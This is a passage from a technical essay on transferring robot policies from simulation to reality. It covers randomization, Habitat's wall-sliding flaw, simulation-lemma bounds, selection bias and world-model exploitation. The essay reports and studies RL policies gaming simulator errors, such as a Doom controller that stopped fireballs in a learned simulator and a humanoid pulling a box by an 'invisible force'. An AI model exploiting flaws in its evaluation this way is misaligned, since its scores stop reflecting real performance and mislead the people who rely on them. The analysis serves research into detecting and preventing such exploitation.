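Random forces probably help because they push the robot into situations that its own actions would not have produced, so the policy has to learn to recover. They also disrupt any trick that depends on the simulator responding identically every time. They can't prepare a policy for a force that always pushes the same way, as in Irpan's example of the magnets, or correct an inaccurate shape in the simulator.

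The policies with memory generally did worse. With full randomization, adding memory lowered the real-world success rate on the reaching task from 62% to 14%, whereas removing memory had hurt the cube policy, so memory isn't a dependable safeguard by itself. Valassakis and colleagues suggest that their six- to eight-second episodes were too short for the policy to work out which simulator it was in, and that more tuning might have helped. The first explanation is plausible, since a cube trial could continue through dozens of targets, which gave that policy more time.

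The study is most useful as a record of the work behind such results. Full randomization involved 31 to 67 parameters, depending on the task. The team guessed the ranges, ran a simple hand-written controller on the real arm and in simulation, and adjusted the ranges until the two sets of movements varied by similar amounts. They then trained the policies, tested them on the arm, and allowed themselves up to two more rounds of adjustment. This took several days. Random forces involved only 7 to 13 parameters, which took a few hours to tune and needed no adjustment after training.

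Valassakis and colleagues argue that published papers, including OpenAI's on the robot hand, "underplay" the effort of tuning, often giving only the final settings. Readers can easily mistake these settings, which result from long tuning, for a ready-made method, but they may not suit another task. Zero-shot transfer here needs the same caution as OpenAI's 2018 result, because real-world trials guided the training.

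### Robots that slid along walls

Kadian and colleagues measured the effect of an exploitable error more directly than any of the three robot teams. They studied Habitat, a simulator of building interiors, in which a policy steers a wheeled robot to given coordinates in an unfamiliar place. At each step the robot can move forward 25 cm, turn 30 degrees or stop, and it succeeds if it stops within 20 cm of the goal. A second score also rewards short routes. For each trial it is

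S × ℓ / max(p, ℓ),

where S is 1 for success and 0 for failure, ℓ is the length of the shortest possible route, and p is the length of the route taken.

When a simulated robot drove into a wall, Habitat let it slide along the surface, whereas a real robot's bump sensors make it stop. Several other simulators also allow sliding because it makes control smoother for human users. Sliding also distorted the route score, because Habitat measured each step as a straight line between the robot's start and end positions, even if that line passed through a wall. Policies learned to take shortcuts by sliding around obstacles, and some of their routes were measured as shorter than the shortest legitimate one.

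To compare simulation with reality, the team arranged cardboard obstacles in a 6.5 by 10 metre room in three different layouts and scanned each layout into Habitat. They ran nine policies on five journeys per layout, three times each, both in the room and in Habitat, which made 405 pairs of trials. The real trials took 40.5 hours with a person watching, while the simulated trials could run in under a minute.

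They summarized the results with the sim-vs-real correlation coefficient,

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²],

where xᵢ and yᵢ are policy i's simulated and real scores, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages. A value of 1 means that real scores rise in a straight line with simulated ones, and a value near 0 means that simulated scores say almost nothing about real ones.

With the settings of a 2019 Habitat competition, the correlation between success rates in simulation and in reality was only 0.18. Nearly all the policies succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their real success rates varied widely. The correlation for the route score was 0.603, and 9 of the 36 pairs of policies ranked in the opposite order in reality, so the competition might have had a different winner on real robots.

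The researchers traced much of the poor correlation to sliding. They then tested the simulator with sliding on and off, each at eleven levels of random error in the robot's movements. Turning sliding off and adding no movement error gave the best match, raising the correlation to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for the route score. Only five pairs of policies now ranked differently in simulation and reality. The competition settings also had no movement error, so the whole improvement over them came from turning off sliding. Surprisingly, adding movement error based on measurements of this type of robot made the simulator less predictive.

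The published scores also make it possible to separate the policies that trained with sliding from those that didn't. These are average route scores in the test room:

| Policies | Simulation with sliding | Simulation without sliding | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three trained with sliding | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Six trained without sliding | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

This comparison applies the diagnostic test for exploitation. With sliding disabled in Habitat, the simulated scores fell to slightly below the real ones. Scores fell more for the policies trained with sliding, as one would expect if they had learned to use it. In a larger set of scanned buildings, their scores fell by 0.27 on average, compared with 0.17 for the others.

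In the table, the six policies that never trained with sliding still scored higher when Habitat allowed it, because collisions hindered them less. Part of the inflation in simulated scores therefore didn't depend on policies learning to exploit sliding. Kadian and colleagues write that policies relying on sliding "fail disastrously" in reality, but the three that trained with it did slightly better on the real robot, on average, than the other six. Their training also differed in the amount of movement error, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sliding on real performance, though sliding clearly made simulated scores misleading.

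The improved correlation of 0.844 is based on only nine policies, so its standard 95% confidence interval is wide, running from about 0.4 to 0.97. The team also chose the best settings with the same policies and room they used to report the result. A test on new policies in a different building would have been stronger evidence.

### Predicting real scores is not the same as transferring

A high correlation doesn't imply a small sim-to-real gap. If every policy lost exactly 40 percentage points in reality, the correlation would still be 1. The coefficient shows whether simulated scores can identify the better policy, but someone still has to measure how well that policy performs in reality.

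In *What Do We Learn from a Large-Scale Study of Pre-Trained Visual Representations*, Silwal, Yadav and colleagues (2023) compared five vision networks, pre-trained on large collections of images or video, by using them to process camera input for robot policies. The four tasks in their main comparison were pushing a cube, reaching a position, picking up a bottle and opening a drawer. Scores on CortexBench, an existing set of simulated tests, had a correlation of −0.475 with success on the real robots. The team then simulated the same four tasks with matching robots, objects and camera positions. They used the same number of demonstrations as in the real-world experiments, and stopped selecting the version of each policy that did best in simulated tests, since that would be impractical on hardware. With these changes, the correlation rose to 0.895.

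That figure is partly due to reaching being easy and pushing being hard in both settings. The correlations for each task, calculated from the published success rates, range from about 0.66 to 0.79. They are still useful for choosing between networks, although each is based on only five networks.

More importantly, the real policies behind the 0.895 had learned from real demonstrations. When Silwal and colleagues ran the simulation-trained policies on the same robots, most of them failed:

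| Task | Range of scores in simulation | Range on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a position | 80% to 97% | 0% |
| Picking up a bottle | 70% to 87% | 0% |
| Pushing a cube | 31% to 44% | 2% to 11% |
| Opening a drawer | 37% to 57% | 10% to 27% |

The same simulations could predict which networks would do well and still produce policies that didn't transfer. The team had matched the general appearance of each scene but had not measured the robots' dynamics or the exact camera positions. Transfer was much better on a fifth task, navigating to the place shown in a photograph, where the policy succeeded in 60% of simulated trials and nine out of ten real ones. That policy had trained by reinforcement learning in 800 scanned homes, whereas the others had imitated between 30 and 150 demonstrations. The team also had to match the simulated camera's field of view to the real one. Since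 the task, training method and amount of data all differed, the experiment can't show which of them led to the better result.

### Who finds the errors

Real-world testing is part of Aljalbout and colleagues' recipe for transfer, which reflects current practice. Engineers design the simulator, reduce its errors and train the policy to handle those that remain. They then test the policy in the real setting, adjust the simulator and train again. The recipe applies to any robot, but Aljalbout and colleagues don't specify which variables matter or what to adjust.

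People supplied that knowledge in every successful case. Hwangbo and colleagues estimate that building a motor model by hand takes at least three weeks, even with a similar published model to start from. Their learned model was quicker to build, but only because the robot already had torque sensors and software to record their readings. Designing the reward for walking took about two days, and the reward for getting up took about a week because safety concerns such as hard impacts were difficult to express as numbers. Andrychowicz and colleagues had to keep repairing the robot hand, and found that it helped to wipe the block with a sticky cloth between camera-based trials.

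Each ingredient protects against a different kind of error and needs a different amount of real experience:

| Ingredient | Protects against | Misses | Contact with reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| System identification | Wrong values for effects in the simulator | Effects the simulator leaves out | Recordings of the machine, often only minutes |
| Domain randomization | Reliance on exact values | Errors common to all the simulators | Measurements for the centres, and often real trials to set the ranges |
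| Random forces | Reliance on perfectly repeatable motion | Steady forces and false shapes | A few runs to set their strength |
| Residual models | Repeatable errors in recorded situations | Situations outside the recordings | Recordings close to what the trained policy does |
| Memory | Differences that the policy can detect and adapt to | Differences that appear too late or never occurred in training | None directly |
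| Limits on actions and sensors | Errors in the movements and signals removed | Errors in those that remain | Enough testing to know what to remove |
| Repair after real trials | Errors that nobody anticipated | Failures that are rare or go unnoticed | Repeated trials, with people watching |

The general part of containment is therefore a procedure for finding and reducing errors. Whether it worked depended on task-specific knowledge, which engineers used to decide where to measure, what to vary and which shortcuts to close. Randomization, even with automatically chosen ranges, would not have led Kadian and colleagues to examine wall collisions, and varying friction or mass would have left sliding along walls possible in every version of the simulator.

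Measuring a simulator problem often takes little effort when engineers already know which parts of the simulator to distrust, as they did for ANYmal and Swift. Finding an unknown problem can take much more, as the 40.5 hours of driving in a single room show. Aljalbout and colleagues describe a less laborious check, which replays recorded real actions in the simulator and measures how far the simulated states stray from the real ones. It needs no new trials, but it only tests the simulator where the real robot has already been. If the recorded robot never touched a wall, the replay would not test how the simulator handles sliding along one.

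## Whether stronger optimization widens the gap

Replaying recorded motions tests a simulator only on movements a robot has already made, and a stronger optimizer may find movements the recordings don't cover. Swift's small network trained for only 50 minutes, so it may have transferred partly because it didn't have time to find the simulator's worst errors. That can't explain every success, because OpenAI's Rubik's Cube policies had about 13,000 years of simulated practice and still worked to some extent. In theory, selecting for high scores favours policies that exploit simulator errors, but a simulator that is accurate enough everywhere limits how much any policy can gain from them.

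### How choosing the best score favours errors

A policy's simulated score S is its real score R plus the simulator's error e for that policy:

S = R + e.

A policy can therefore get the highest simulated score because it is good or because the simulator overestimates its performance. Suppose that every candidate is equally good in reality, with R = 0, and that the errors are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A policy picked at random has an average error of zero. But the highest simulated score, which is entirely error, averages about 1.5 among 10 candidates, 3.2 among 1,000 and 4.9 among a million.

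In this example the search widens the gap but does no harm, since every candidate would have performed equally well. Suppose instead that real scores also vary, with the same bell-shaped spread as the errors. On average, half of the winner's simulated score is then real:

| Candidates | Winner's simulated score | Winner's real score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
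| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

The gap between simulated and real performance triples, but real performance also triples. An engineer who only wants the best robot should therefore keep searching, but anyone who has to rely on the simulated score should trust it less as the search grows.

Rare, large errors are more dangerous. Suppose one policy in a thousand uses a bug that adds 10 to its simulated score and subtracts 5 from its real score. The chance that at least one candidate uses the bug is about 1% with ten candidates and 63% with a thousand. With a million candidates, the policy with the highest simulated score almost certainly uses the bug. It scores about 14.6 in simulation and −2.7 in reality, which is worse than a policy picked at random.

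Reinforcement learning doesn't draw policies at random, so the number of training steps doesn't show how much the simulator overstates their performance. Each new policy is a slight change to the last one and shares most of its scoring errors, so the effective number of candidates is much smaller than the number of steps. But training favors changes that raise the score, so it can gradually reach a simulator error that random sampling would almost never find.

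Roboticists have suspected for some time that stronger optimization widens the gap. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, by Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, traces the idea to Koos and colleagues, who proposed in 2010 that the fittest solutions in simulation often rely on poorly simulated phenomena. Koos and colleagues therefore selected controllers for transferability as well as simulated score, and later used real trials to predict which controllers would transfer.

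### Simulation optimization bias

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, give this kind of inflation a precise definition for randomized simulators. Let J(θ, ξ) be the expected score of a policy with parameters θ in a simulator with physical properties ξ, and let Ĵₙ(θ) be its average score in n randomly drawn simulators. The simulation optimization bias is

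b = E[max Ĵₙ(θ)] − max E[J(θ, ξ)],

where both maxima are over θ and E is an average over random draws of simulators. The first term is the best score an optimizer can reach in the n simulators it happens to have. The second is the best score that any one policy can achieve across all possible simulators. The bias is never negative, and on average it doesn't grow as n increases.

For example, suppose a bottle is equally likely to be heavier on its left or right side, and a gripper must choose a side before it can find out which is heavier. It earns 1 for choosing correctly and 0 otherwise, so no policy can average more than 0.5. With one simulator, the best policy scores 1 in that simulator, so the bias is 0.5. Two randomly drawn simulators agree half the time, so the best score averages 0.75 and the bias is 0.25. With 100 simulators, the bias is about 0.04.

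Muratore, Gienger and Peters use a related estimate to decide when to stop training. Their program trains a candidate policy in one set of random simulators, then continues training copies of it in other sets. If the copies do much better than the candidate in those other sets, the candidate probably fits the first set too closely, so the program starts again with more simulators. Otherwise it accepts the candidate.

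They tested policies on two real machines, a tilting plate that must centre a ball and a cart that must balance a pole. Policies trained in a single simulator solved both tasks in simulation, but on the real machines they succeeded in only two trials with the ball and none with the cart. Policies trained in randomized simulators mostly worked. As with the puck and the cube, the failures could reflect either exploitation or fragility.

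The definition assumes that the real machine comes from the same distribution as the simulators. If every simulator leaves out magnetism, drawing more of them can shrink the bias almost to zero, but the force will still be missing. The bias therefore measures only the part of the problem that comes from training on too few simulators. Using extra computing power to search harder within a fixed set of simulators tends to widen the gap by inflating the score, while using it to add simulators tends to reduce that inflation.

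### A limit on what any policy can gain

The normal distribution in the selection example allows errors of any size. The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, puts a ceiling on them. It assumes that the simulator and reality share the same states and actions, and that each step earns a reward between 0 and 1. As Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it, every policy and every starting state then satisfy

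|V_real − V_sim| ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_T/[2(1 − γ)²],

where V is the expected total reward and γ is the discount factor. The largest error in the expected reward at any state is ε_R. The largest transition error, ε_T, is an L1 distance: the sum of the absolute differences between the real and simulated probabilities of each possible next state. It is 0 for a perfect simulator and 2 for one that always predicts the wrong state.

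With γ = 0.99, a policy can earn at most 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. If the simulated rewards are exact and the transition error is 0.01, the gap is at most

0.99 × 0.01/(2 × 0.01²) = 49.5.

No amount of training can widen the gap beyond 49.5 as long as those conditions hold. But that limit is still about half of the most a policy could earn, even though the simulator misplaces only half a percent of the probability at each step.

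The original bound is too pessimistic because the errors it adds up eventually exceed the total probability available. Lobel and Parr derive the exact maximum, which is 33.1 in this example. Their two-state worst case is like a robot that earns 1 point per step while it stays upright. The robot never falls in simulation, so it earns 100, but in reality it has a 0.5% chance of falling at each step and earns nothing afterwards, so it averages 66.9.

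Looking less far ahead makes the original bound much smaller. With γ = 0.9 and the same transition error, it is 0.45 out of a possible 10, or 4.5% instead of 49.5%.

The lemma is weak because ε_T must hold for every state and action, including untested ones. Suppose a simulator has 1,000 states and is exactly right in 999 of them but completely wrong in the last. Its average error across states is 2/1,000 = 0.002, which looks better than the 0.01 above. But its largest error is 2, and even Lobel and Parr's tighter formula then allows a gap of 99 out of 100. If the recorded data never include the bad state, validation will find no error. Optimization will still favor policies that reach that state if they can earn a false reward there. Singh's failed policies, which moved far outside the recorded data, show that training does take policies into such regions.

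The L1 distance also works poorly for robots. If a simulator places a foot a micrometre from where it really lands, the L1 error is 2 because the predicted state is different, even though the mistake is harmless. *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Qian, Storkey and He, 2026) instead uses the Wasserstein distance, which also measures how far apart the real and predicted states are. Its bound on the loss caused by a changed environment stays small for tiny displacements if similar states have similar values, but this is often untrue when a robot makes contact with something.

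*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026), from Google Research, makes too strong a general claim when it states that a powerful optimizer will "inevitably" exploit a simulator's tiniest inaccuracies and that the resulting policies fail catastrophically in reality. The simulation lemma rules out a large gap between simulated and real performance if the inaccuracies are tiny everywhere and the planning horizon isn't too long. Policies trained in simulators with known errors have also transferred successfully to several real robots.

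*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves a weaker theorem that sounds similar. It calls a simulator exploitable if some policy A does better than some policy B in reality but worse in the simulator. For problems with finitely many states and actions, the paper shows that a simulator is exploitable on any policy set that includes all small variations of some policy, unless it ranks every policy in the set correctly or gives them all the same score. This holds even when the set contains only nearly optimal policies, so restricting the search to good policies doesn't prevent exploitability.

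However, the theorem counts even a reversal of a millionth of a point, whether or not any optimizer would find it. The paper therefore also considers when both differences can exceed a given tolerance. For the transition error in the example above, it can rule out reversals larger than 1 point on both sides only if 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps a policy looks ahead, is at most about 15. At 100 steps, it can rule out only those larger than 33.1 points, which matches Lobel and Parr's bound. Some exploitability is unavoidable, but how much it matters depends on how large the errors are and how long they accumulate.

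### Policies that exploit learned simulators

Learned simulators, or world models, provide a more direct test. These neural networks are often least reliable where they had little training data. If the network imitates a video game, researchers can easily measure the gap by running each policy in the actual game.

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a controller in a learned simulation of a scenario from the game *Doom*, in which the player has to dodge monsters' fireballs. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. To build the simulation, they recorded 10,000 games played at random and trained networks to compress each image into 64 numbers, predict the next 64, and predict whether the player would die. They then used an evolutionary optimizer to train the controller, which had only 1,088 parameters, entirely inside this simulation.

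In Ha and Schmidhuber's early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from firing, and it could also make a fireball vanish as it formed. Neither trick works in the actual game. The exploitation is unusually clear because the researchers could see both the false event and the behaviour that caused it. They explain that such a policy usually visits states unlike those in the training data. Their controller also received the prediction network's internal state, which made the network easier to manipulate. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes the agent as optimizing "against the quirks of a neural network".

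To make cheating harder, Ha and Schmidhuber raised the "temperature", a setting that controls how random the network's predictions are. They trained a controller at each of five temperatures, then averaged its score over 100 actual games:

| Temperature | Score in the learned game | Score in the actual game | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 | 1,893 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 | 1,864 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 | 277 |
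| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 | −174 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 | −21 |

A random policy averaged 210 in the actual game, so the two controllers with nearly perfect scores in the imagined game had learned no useful skill. Adding more randomness to the imagined game removed almost all of the gap between imagined and actual scores, and produced a controller that beat the best published score of 820. Too much randomness made the imagined game so difficult that the controller learned less, although its results in the actual game became more consistent.

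The lowest temperature, 0.10, is a less convincing case of exploitation than it appears, because the monsters never fired, whatever the controller did. Even standing still would have earned a nearly perfect score, so the controller didn't have to find a trick. Choosing the temperature also required testing in the actual game, because someone who had only the scores from the learned simulator would have picked 0.10, the setting with the lowest actual score. Ha and Schmidhuber changed the simulator but kept the optimizer the same, so their table shows how randomness affects the gap but not how stronger optimization does.

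They expected harder tasks to need repeated rounds of training a policy, running it in the real environment and improving the model with the new data. *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026) reports one such round on a Unitree G1 humanoid that was learning to grab a box. In the learned simulator, the policy could pull the box closer while the robot's hand was well away from it, as if by an "invisible force". The researchers ran the exploiting policy on the real robot and retrained the simulator on the recordings, after which the simulated box no longer moved by itself.

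This is the same idea as recording Swift's errors while it raced, except that the G1's policy was already known to be exploiting the simulator. It uses a strong optimizer to find the simulator's errors. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a survey, calls such exploitation the most stringent test of a learned simulator, because it can reveal errors that validation on recorded data misses. The approach depends on being able to run a bad policy safely. A robot that grabs at empty air does little damage, but a software agent that exploits a model of a bank's payment system could do much more if it were run on the real system.

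Other remedies try to prevent the exploit during training. *WoVR* (2026) addresses robot policies that learn from imagined video, where small errors can build up until the simulator shows success when the real robot would have failed. It starts imagined attempts near the decisive moments of a task, such as first contact with an object. The simulator then has fewer steps to predict, which the lemma implies should help. But the policy still depends on accurate predictions at those moments, and contact is among the hardest things to predict.

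*HaWMPO* (2026) adds a network that estimates when the simulator is hallucinating, and reduces the reward for the worst-affected parts of an attempt. This could work well if the network detects the errors that matter. But a policy may learn to exploit the detector's errors as well as the simulator's, and too large a penalty can discourage useful behaviour. Under Singh's uncertainty penalty, for example, a simulated robot learned to end the episode at once.

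The Google Research paper treats the problem as a game between the simulator and the policy. The policy acts as an adversary that searches for the simulator's mistakes, and the simulator learns to withstand it. This concentrates the simulator's accuracy on behaviour an optimizer would choose rather than on average behaviour. The simulator still learns from real data, though, so it can't be expected to correct mistakes in situations the data don't cover.

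### Remedies borrowed from overfitting

In a 2022 essay, the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein compared all such failures to overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones. In both cases, an optimizer improves a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the real goal. At first, performance on the goal improves too. Once no changes are left that improve both, further progress on the proxy can make performance on the goal much worse. Sohl-Dickstein calls this the strong version of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

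The word "strong" matters because, as Sohl-Dickstein points out, selection among noisy scores explains why the gap grows but not why performance on the goal itself would get worse. The selection example supports this, since real scores kept rising until the bug put the two scores in conflict.

Sohl-Dickstein proposes that the standard remedies for overfitting may also help when people optimize other proxies. Several of them resemble what roboticists already do:

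- Improving the proxy is what system identification does for a simulator.
- Penalizing extreme behaviour is what ANYmal's smoothness penalty did.
- Adding noise is what random forces and a higher temperature do.
- Restricting capacity is what limits on actions and sensors do, in a loose sense.

Some theory also supports treating a simulator as a proxy. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that whenever a wrong simulator reverses the ranking of two policies, some wrong reward in a correct simulator would reverse it too. Muratore, Ramos and colleagues describe domain randomization as a form of regularization, which discourages overfitting.

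The comparison with overfitting is imperfect because the errors have different sources. Overfitting comes mainly from having too few examples, so more examples of the same kind reduce it. A force missing from a simulator is a systematic error, so another billion steps in that simulator will contain the same mistake. Qian and colleagues express this distinction mathematically by splitting the difference between an agent's performance in training and in deployment into one part due to a changed environment and another due to learning from limited experience. Their theory suggests that regularization reduces the second part. Both regularization and domain randomization helped in their experiments, but the tasks were simulations of driving a taxi and walking along a cliff, each on a small grid.

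In early stopping, researchers track a model's performance on separate validation data and stop training when it begins to fall, even if performance on the training data is still rising. Sohl-Dickstein calls this the single most effective tool against catastrophic overfitting. It works because the validation data come from the situation in which the model will be used. A second simulator with the same missing force wouldn't reveal the drop in real performance, so a roboticist would have to test the policy on the real machine at intervals. Muratore, Gienger and Peters avoid real trials by validating in other randomized simulators, which works only for errors that vary between those simulators.

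Sohl-Dickstein's last remedy is to increase capacity, because very large models often fit their training data without behaving wildly elsewhere. This remedy seems the least likely to carry over to simulators. A larger network can learn to walk properly, but it can also learn when exploiting a simulator bug yields more reward, and if the reward favours the bug, extra capacity will not make it walk instead. Sohl-Dickstein also warns against simply making institutions better at pursuing the wrong goals. The comparison is useful as a source of ideas to test, which is how the essay offers it. For simulators, remedies that add new information about reality seem more likely to work than those that only restrain the optimizer.

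### What a direct test would need

None of the robot or learned-simulator studies above trained a policy for different lengths of time in an unchanged simulator and then tested each version on the real system. The closest comparisons have mixed results.

Gupta and colleagues' cube-turning policy with ordinary exploration lost less than half a rotation when moved from simulation to the real hand. The DeXtreme policy with hand-set ranges, which had about 40 times as much training, lost more than 20. More training went with a much wider gap but also with better real performance, as in the selection example without the bug. The comparison is rough, and Gupta and colleagues' policy managed only nine rotations, so it could not have lost 20.

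OpenAI's block-turning policies suggest that stronger optimization can narrow the gap. Between the last two versions with automatic randomization, the median on the real hand rose from 12.5 to 42, while the simulated median stayed at its limit of 50. The better policy had trained for longer, but also in more varied simulators, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. It does show that more training doesn't have to widen the gap if the simulators improve too.

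In a cleaner experiment, researchers would save copies of a policy at, say, eight points during one training run and test each copy 50 times on the robot. Kadian and colleagues' 405 real trials took 40.5 hours, so these 400 would take about 40. If one copy succeeded 80% of the time, the researchers would reliably detect a later fall to about 55%, but could easily miss a much smaller one. They would need to shuffle the order of the trials, so that they didn't mistake wear on the robot for an effect of training, and repeat the experiment with several training runs. If real scores levelled off while simulated ones kept rising, further training would be widening the gap without reducing real performance. If real scores fell, the researchers could correct the suspected simulator error and rerun the later copies to check for exploitation.
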